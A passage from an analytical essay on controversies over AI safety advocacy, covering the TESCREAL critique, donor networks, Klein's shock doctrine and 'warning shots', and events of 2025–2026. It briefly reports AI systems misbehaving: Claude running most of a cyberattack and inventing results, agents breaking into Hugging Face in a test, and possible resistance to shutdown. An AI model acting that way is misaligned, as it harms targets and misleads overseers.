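Brennan also argues that longtermism makes little difference to the dispute about AI, and that Torres and the longtermists mostly disagree about facts. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone within 30 years has reason enough for alarm in the danger to the eight billion people now alive, even without caring about trillions of unborn people. Someone who thinks it won't will worry more about climate change.

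James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh object to the TESCREAL critique from the left. In their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they compared it to a conspiracy theory and defended a left-wing futurism. They were still making the case in 2025, on the Bungacast episode *Are we living in fast times?*

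Torres answers all three in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* Torres says Hughes and Sennesh wrote before the paper existed and relied on a handful of social media posts. Torres denies claiming that everyone in the bundle agrees, and now limits membership to people who want humanity to create a posthuman species. As for opposed groups, Torres calls the worldviews of Yudkowsky and the accelerationist Gil Verdon "identical twins" apart from one significant difference: Yudkowsky wants superintelligent AI to share human values and would stop research until that is possible.

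That difference decides which laws each man would support. The category may explain where Silicon Valley's ideas about the future came from, but it can't be used to predict whether a member will campaign for or against a moratorium. Torres's membership rule also excludes people who fear extinction but have no wish for posthumans, so Gebru and Torres's history can't discredit safety advocates as a group.

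### What an idea's ancestry can show

Galton also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, which scientists still use because anyone can check the mathematics without sharing his views on breeding. Researchers can likewise study how AI systems behave to test the claim that a capable one might resist being switched off. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the argument from ancestry to Gebru and Torres, tracing their rhetoric to theological debates of the early and mid twentieth century. If doubtful origins were enough to refute an idea, they would also refute Gebru and Torres's ideas.

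History is useful for finding assumptions that people have inherited without examining them. Some arguments about AGI rest on the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity and that more of it always brings more power. Eugenicists made a similar assumption about people. This is a good reason to ask whether the assumption holds for machines, but the answer has to come from evidence about machines.

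Anthropic raised $704 million in its first year, according to Globaia's account of the paper, including $500 million from companies run by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, gave $30 million to OpenAI and about $5 million to the Center for AI Safety, which later published the extinction statement. Much the same circle of donors therefore financed both companies that build frontier models and people who warn about them. This doesn't show that the donors wrote the warnings, but it is a reason to want evidence from people outside the circle, such as the academic surveys Alexander cites.

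The history also suggests how a sincere fear can serve a company. If someone is bound to build AGI, and a careless builder might destroy the world, then careful people seem to have a duty to build it first. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which applies the TESCREAL critique to anti-Black racism, argues that the threat of apocalypse drives believers to develop AGI first rather than stopping them from developing it. This explains OpenAI and Anthropic better than the theory that their founders invented the danger to shut out startups.

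### Voluntary safety and company influence

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2025 that safety policy had drawn governments closer to industry through voluntary measures led by the companies. In July 2023, for example, the White House announced nonbinding safety commitments from seven AI companies. Government testers in Britain and the United States also needed developers' consent to examine models before release. An official who needs a company's permission to do the job has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and the company can point to the arrangement when someone proposes a law.

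AI Now describes capture through rules that are too weak, whereas Ng feared rules that were too strict for small developers. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had fears closer to AI Now's. Safety advocates are less clearly to blame, since many of them backed binding measures such as SB 1047, which the largest developers fought. Company resistance explains the preference for voluntary measures at least as well as the advocates' wishes do. AI Now's criticism applies best to advocates who accepted voluntary measures as a substitute for law.

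### Whether talk of extinction diverts attention

Researchers have tested the claim of diversion directly, at least for members of the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. If frightening headlines about the future crowd out other worries, people who read them should become less concerned about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

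The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which remained much greater. Hoes, who referred to "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result, was no ally of those predicting catastrophe, so the result is harder to dismiss as advocacy.

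*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Reading some headlines in a survey differs from living through months of news coverage. More importantly, time and money are scarce in a way that concern is not. A respondent can be very worried about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a parliamentary committee that spends a day on one has a day less for the other, and a foundation can't give the same dollar to both. An experiment on individual opinion can't measure either trade-off.

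Extinction also seems a poor subject for frightening the public into action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. But a campaign that fails to mobilise the public can still persuade officials. By late 2023 the White House and Downing Street were discussing existential risk. Britain's House of Lords did not rule out catastrophe, but it considered the fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts.

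Two of the largest measures of the period dealt with both kinds of harm. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates hiring software as well as the most powerful general models. Lawmakers can evidently write rules for both at once. It is harder to establish whether they would have done more about discrimination without the warnings about extinction. That would require comparing hearings, grants and enforcement before and after the spring of 2023, while allowing for the arrival of ChatGPT, which increased attention to every kind of AI risk.

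## The charge of exploiting crises, and the answers

Some critics object more to when advocates ask for AI safety rules than to who gains from them. They say advocates keep a programme ready and push it through after an incident, while people are too frightened to examine it. The journalist Naomi Klein described this kind of politics in *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), although she was accusing free-market economists and the governments they advised.

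### How the shock doctrine works

A war, a coup or a natural disaster leaves people disoriented and busy getting by. Before opponents can organise, officials enact a programme that a small group had already prepared and that voters would probably reject in ordinary times. In Chile, economists trained at the University of Chicago had finished a thick economic plan, nicknamed "the brick", by the time the army overthrew President Salvador Allende in September 1973. The junta drew on it to privatise companies and cut public spending. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, officials handed most of the city's public schools to private operators. Klein counted 7 of these charter schools before the storm and 31 less than two years later, when many poor residents had still not returned.

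Klein emphasizes a remark by the Chicago economist Milton Friedman in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*: "Only a crisis—actual or perceived—produces real change." Friedman added that what people do next depends on "the ideas that are lying around", and he thought his job was to keep such ideas available until politicians had to take them up. Klein treats this as a confession, but it is also close to Kingdon's neutral account of policy windows, and Klein wants her own side to be ready for a crisis too. In *This Changes Everything* (2014), she hoped that climate change could become a "People's Shock", which popular movements would use to spread power more widely.

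### Who makes the charge

Klein's phrase has not caught on among critics of AI safety advocates, who talk about panics, stunts and hoaxes instead. Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, written for a conservative blog, pointed out that doomsday warnings coincided with a push for new regulations. Lind (2026) comes nearer to Klein's argument in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, where he says that rushed regulation is bad regulation and that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with the dangers of AI. He also argues that AI is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence, which would make a single hurried law a poor fit for most of them.

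Lind cites President Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as unlikely allies who both want to rely on existing law. But Khan supports Lind's position less than he suggests, because she wrote that officials should enforce current laws alongside "any new efforts", which leaves room for new laws.

Klein's own writing on AI has other targets. Klein (2023), in *AI machines aren’t ‘hallucinating’. But their makers are*, accused technology executives of kidding themselves about the benefits of their products. Klein (2026), in *Reframing Impact*, said that technology companies, fossil fuel producers and the state prop one another up, and that governments buy faulty AI "because they are afraid of being left behind". Fear drives policy in that account too, but AI companies are the ones that profit from it.

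In September 2026 Klein and Astra Taylor published *End Times Fascism and the Fight for the Living World*. According to The Intercept's *Apocalypse Now* (2026), the book describes an alliance of religious fundamentalists, ethnonationalists and technology "accelerationists" who expect the world to collapse and their own group to survive. Unlike the accelerationists, who want to speed up AI development, safety advocates want to slow it down. Opinions about AI are also easily misattributed to Klein. Democracy Now!, for example, invited her to disown a viral quotation that it had itself attributed to her.

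### Preparing, welcoming, exaggerating and staging

Exploiting a crisis can mean anything from prudent preparation to fraud. Advocates prepare for a crisis when they draft a bill beforehand. They welcome one when they hope for it, or let it happen when they could have prevented it. They exaggerate when they overstate a real event or blame AI for harm it did not cause. They stage a crisis when they secretly arrange an event that would not otherwise have happened.

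Klein's critique clearly applies to exaggerating or staging a crisis, because people can't give informed consent to a policy if they are misled about what happened. It also applies to an advocate who accepts other people's suffering in exchange for a law. Preparation is harder to condemn on her terms, since she recommends it. She objected that the planners in Chile and New Orleans relied on the public being unable to resist.

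Campaigners who publish a bill and argue for it in calm times are not relying on a crisis to pass something voters would otherwise reject. If voters already favour AI regulation but care more about jobs and prices, a crisis only makes a policy they accept seem more urgent. But Klein's objection to Friedman's supporters also applies to the bill's supporters if voters would reject it without a crisis.

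### What advocates say about warning shots

Advocates call an AI incident a warning shot if it falls short of catastrophe but shows people a larger danger. Some of them discuss how to use one in terms similar to Friedman's. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to halt frontier AI development. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies their 2025 book, takes the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a precedent. Some American officials already wanted to topple the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, and "then an excuse appeared". Yudkowsky and Soares say that if enough politicians were ready in advance, they might likewise use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

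This is an awkward precedent, because occupied Iraq is one of the main cases in Klein's book. Anyone who cites it also concedes that the remedy may have little to do with the disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any warning shot to come from a fairly weak AI, since they think a superintelligent one would leave nobody able to respond. But they advise against "doing nothing and praying for a minor catastrophe", and they doubt that people would learn from one. After Covid-19, governments did not ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory accident as the cause of the pandemic.

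Other supporters of a halt have listed eight conditions for a successful warning shot. The event must be likely, early enough to matter, shocking, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it, and must turn against AI development instead of demanding more AI for defence. A well-formed policy must be available, and advocates must be in a position to promote it.

The last condition is Friedman's point about ideas lying around. The condition about blame is more troubling, because it requires only that people perceive AI as the cause, whether or not it was. That may accurately describe how opinion changes, but a campaigner could take it as permission to exaggerate. The list's creators use it to argue against waiting for a disaster. An AI-assisted pandemic, for example, might be impossible to trace to AI and could lead governments to want more AI in medicine.

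The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne suggested that it might be better to let AI accidents happen, and use them to win a ban on dangerous research, than to keep preventing them. Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to raise the risk of serious harm to build support for a policy that might turn out to be unnecessary.

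Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use mass unemployment. They write that in the short run this might mean supporting faster automation and opposing measures that soften its effects, because "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". Some advocates would speed up automation while others organised the backlash. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the plan could undermine itself if the public found out.

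That proposal combines deliberate hardship with a concealed plan, so Klein's critique fits it well. However, Sterri and Skjelbred imagine an idealised movement whose members nearly all follow the same strategy, and they themselves call it ethically dubious. Their paper is evidence that some academics have thought about exploiting a crisis, but a critic would need other evidence to show that any organisation is doing it.

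Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, considers it callous to hope for disasters, since her aim is to prevent them. She also thinks that hoping for them would not work as a strategy. Suppose an AI system killed several thousand patients in intensive care. The news would come from one hospital at a time, and officials might blame a power cut at the first and faulty software at the next. Much of the public would have lost interest before investigators found the real cause.

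Elmore would instead explain the danger to people beforehand, so that they can understand an incident when it happens. Klein recommends much the same protection against the shock doctrine, arguing that people who already understand what is happening to them are harder to confuse.

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, the policy writer Anton Leicht reports that people with politically hopeless proposals often say a coming shock will make those proposals possible. He thinks waiting for a crisis is a mistake because near misses seldom make national news, job losses may come too gradually to cause alarm, and investigators may discover AI's part in a cyberattack long after politicians have responded to it.

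A shock could also help groups other than AI safety advocates. If the first big scandal involved deepfakes or redundancies, officials would call in other experts and write laws for those problems. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, which France built against Germany in the 1930s and German forces went around in 1940.

Advocates were not even well prepared for an emergency. An April opinion piece in The Progressive (2026) complained that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the measures that came closest to preparing for one, provided for continuing oversight rather than crisis response.

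### The cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, and that the AI had carried out most of the operation with little human supervision. Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher AI regulation. Yann LeCun, then reportedly preparing to leave Meta, replied that companies were scaring people with "dubious studies" to get rules that would shut out open models. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* gives a short account of the exchange.

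LeCun accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and he had some grounds for suspicion. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for outsiders to check how much the AI had done alone. But Anthropic volunteered that Claude had sometimes invented results, including login details that did not work, which a company trying to frighten people might have left out. Anthropic's central claim has become easier to believe since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

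LeCun's explanation of the motive is weaker. The hackers used a closed model, so the incident embarrassed Anthropic and gave no direct reason to restrict open ones. It did illustrate how much more easily the developer of a closed model can stop misuse, but Anthropic did not use the report to promote a bill. Anthropic asked in the report why anyone should keep developing such models, and answered that defenders need the same abilities. That argument helps Anthropic's sales more than it helps the case for regulation. Murphy used the incident to demand legislation, and Congress passed none in response.

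### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In a post on X, he accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. PBS News Hour reported the next day that the post had more than 70 million views, and the total passed 170 million within three weeks.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with earlier departures. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Three of Anthropic's safety researchers publicly supported Coxon. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.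 Within about two days, Republican Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

David Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic". He also suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

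Coxon may well have planned his post carefully, as people who resign in protest often do. To show that someone staged the affair, Sacks would need evidence that a person or company with something to gain arranged the resignation or its spread. Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely candidates, because Coxon attacked both in the post. A planner would also have had little reason to expect such a response, because more senior people had resigned earlier with much the same warning and reached far smaller audiences.

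Lichtenberg offers two other explanations. The first is that the public had already turned against data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent of respondents did not think it was good to build them rapidly, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. The second is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true or false warnings, so the number of views is not evidence that Coxon was right, nor does the speed of the response suggest that anyone staged it.

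The data centre explanation should worry safety advocates too. Someone who is angry about an electricity bill may support an AI pause without having considered the argument that AI could cause human extinction. An advocate who presented that anger as agreement with the argument would be exaggerating, even if Coxon's post was sincere.

### Who pays for persuasion

Safety advocates had been paying to reach the public well before Coxon resigned. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that the movement then turned to social video. The campaign group ControlAI drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the popular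 science show *SciShow* drew 1.8 million.

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, defended the approach, saying there was a "massive awareness gap with the public". Hiding sponsorship is deceptive, but even a video that discloses its sponsor is not independent confirmation of the warning.

The backlash against Coxon had organised support as well. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston (2026) examined more than 10,000 posts on X, which he collected using AI tools and keyword searches. Johnston has a side in the dispute, as he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies to keep their safety promises. He identified dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and arguing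 that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary.

Every line of attack became much more common just after Coxon resigned. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. They included Leading the Future, an advocacy group, and Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of the political work. He also found many posts by people with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who regard the fears as industry hype.

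The study shows that people with a financial or political interest helped to spread the backlash. It is weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign, because everyone was reacting to the same news and a simultaneous rise would have happened without one. Johnston also chose accounts because they promoted the backlash, so their share of the whole debate is unknown. Comparing the two sides would require the same analysis of the accounts that spread Coxon's warning. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups promote fears about AI and deserve scepticism, and concludes that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

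### The White House Accord

Some proposals were ready when the public became alarmed. Anthropic had published its testing framework in June, and it gave a draft bill based on those ideas to a few congressional offices. The draft leaked in October. Circulating a bill privately while the public is frightened resembles what Klein described, although Anthropic had publicly argued for the bill's main ideas for months. Safety advocates were also not united behind the draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected both to its terms and to Anthropic's willingness to offer such a compromise.

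The first national result was a set of voluntary commitments, much milder than a licensing law or a pause. AI companies and President Trump signed these commitments, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September, three weeks after Coxon resigned. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

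The 2023 pause letter had called for independent audits, so advocates got part of what they had asked for, but without a law to enforce it. If the alarm of September 2026 let anyone settle policy before the public could deliberate, it was the president and the companies, whose voluntary agreement needed no vote in Congress.
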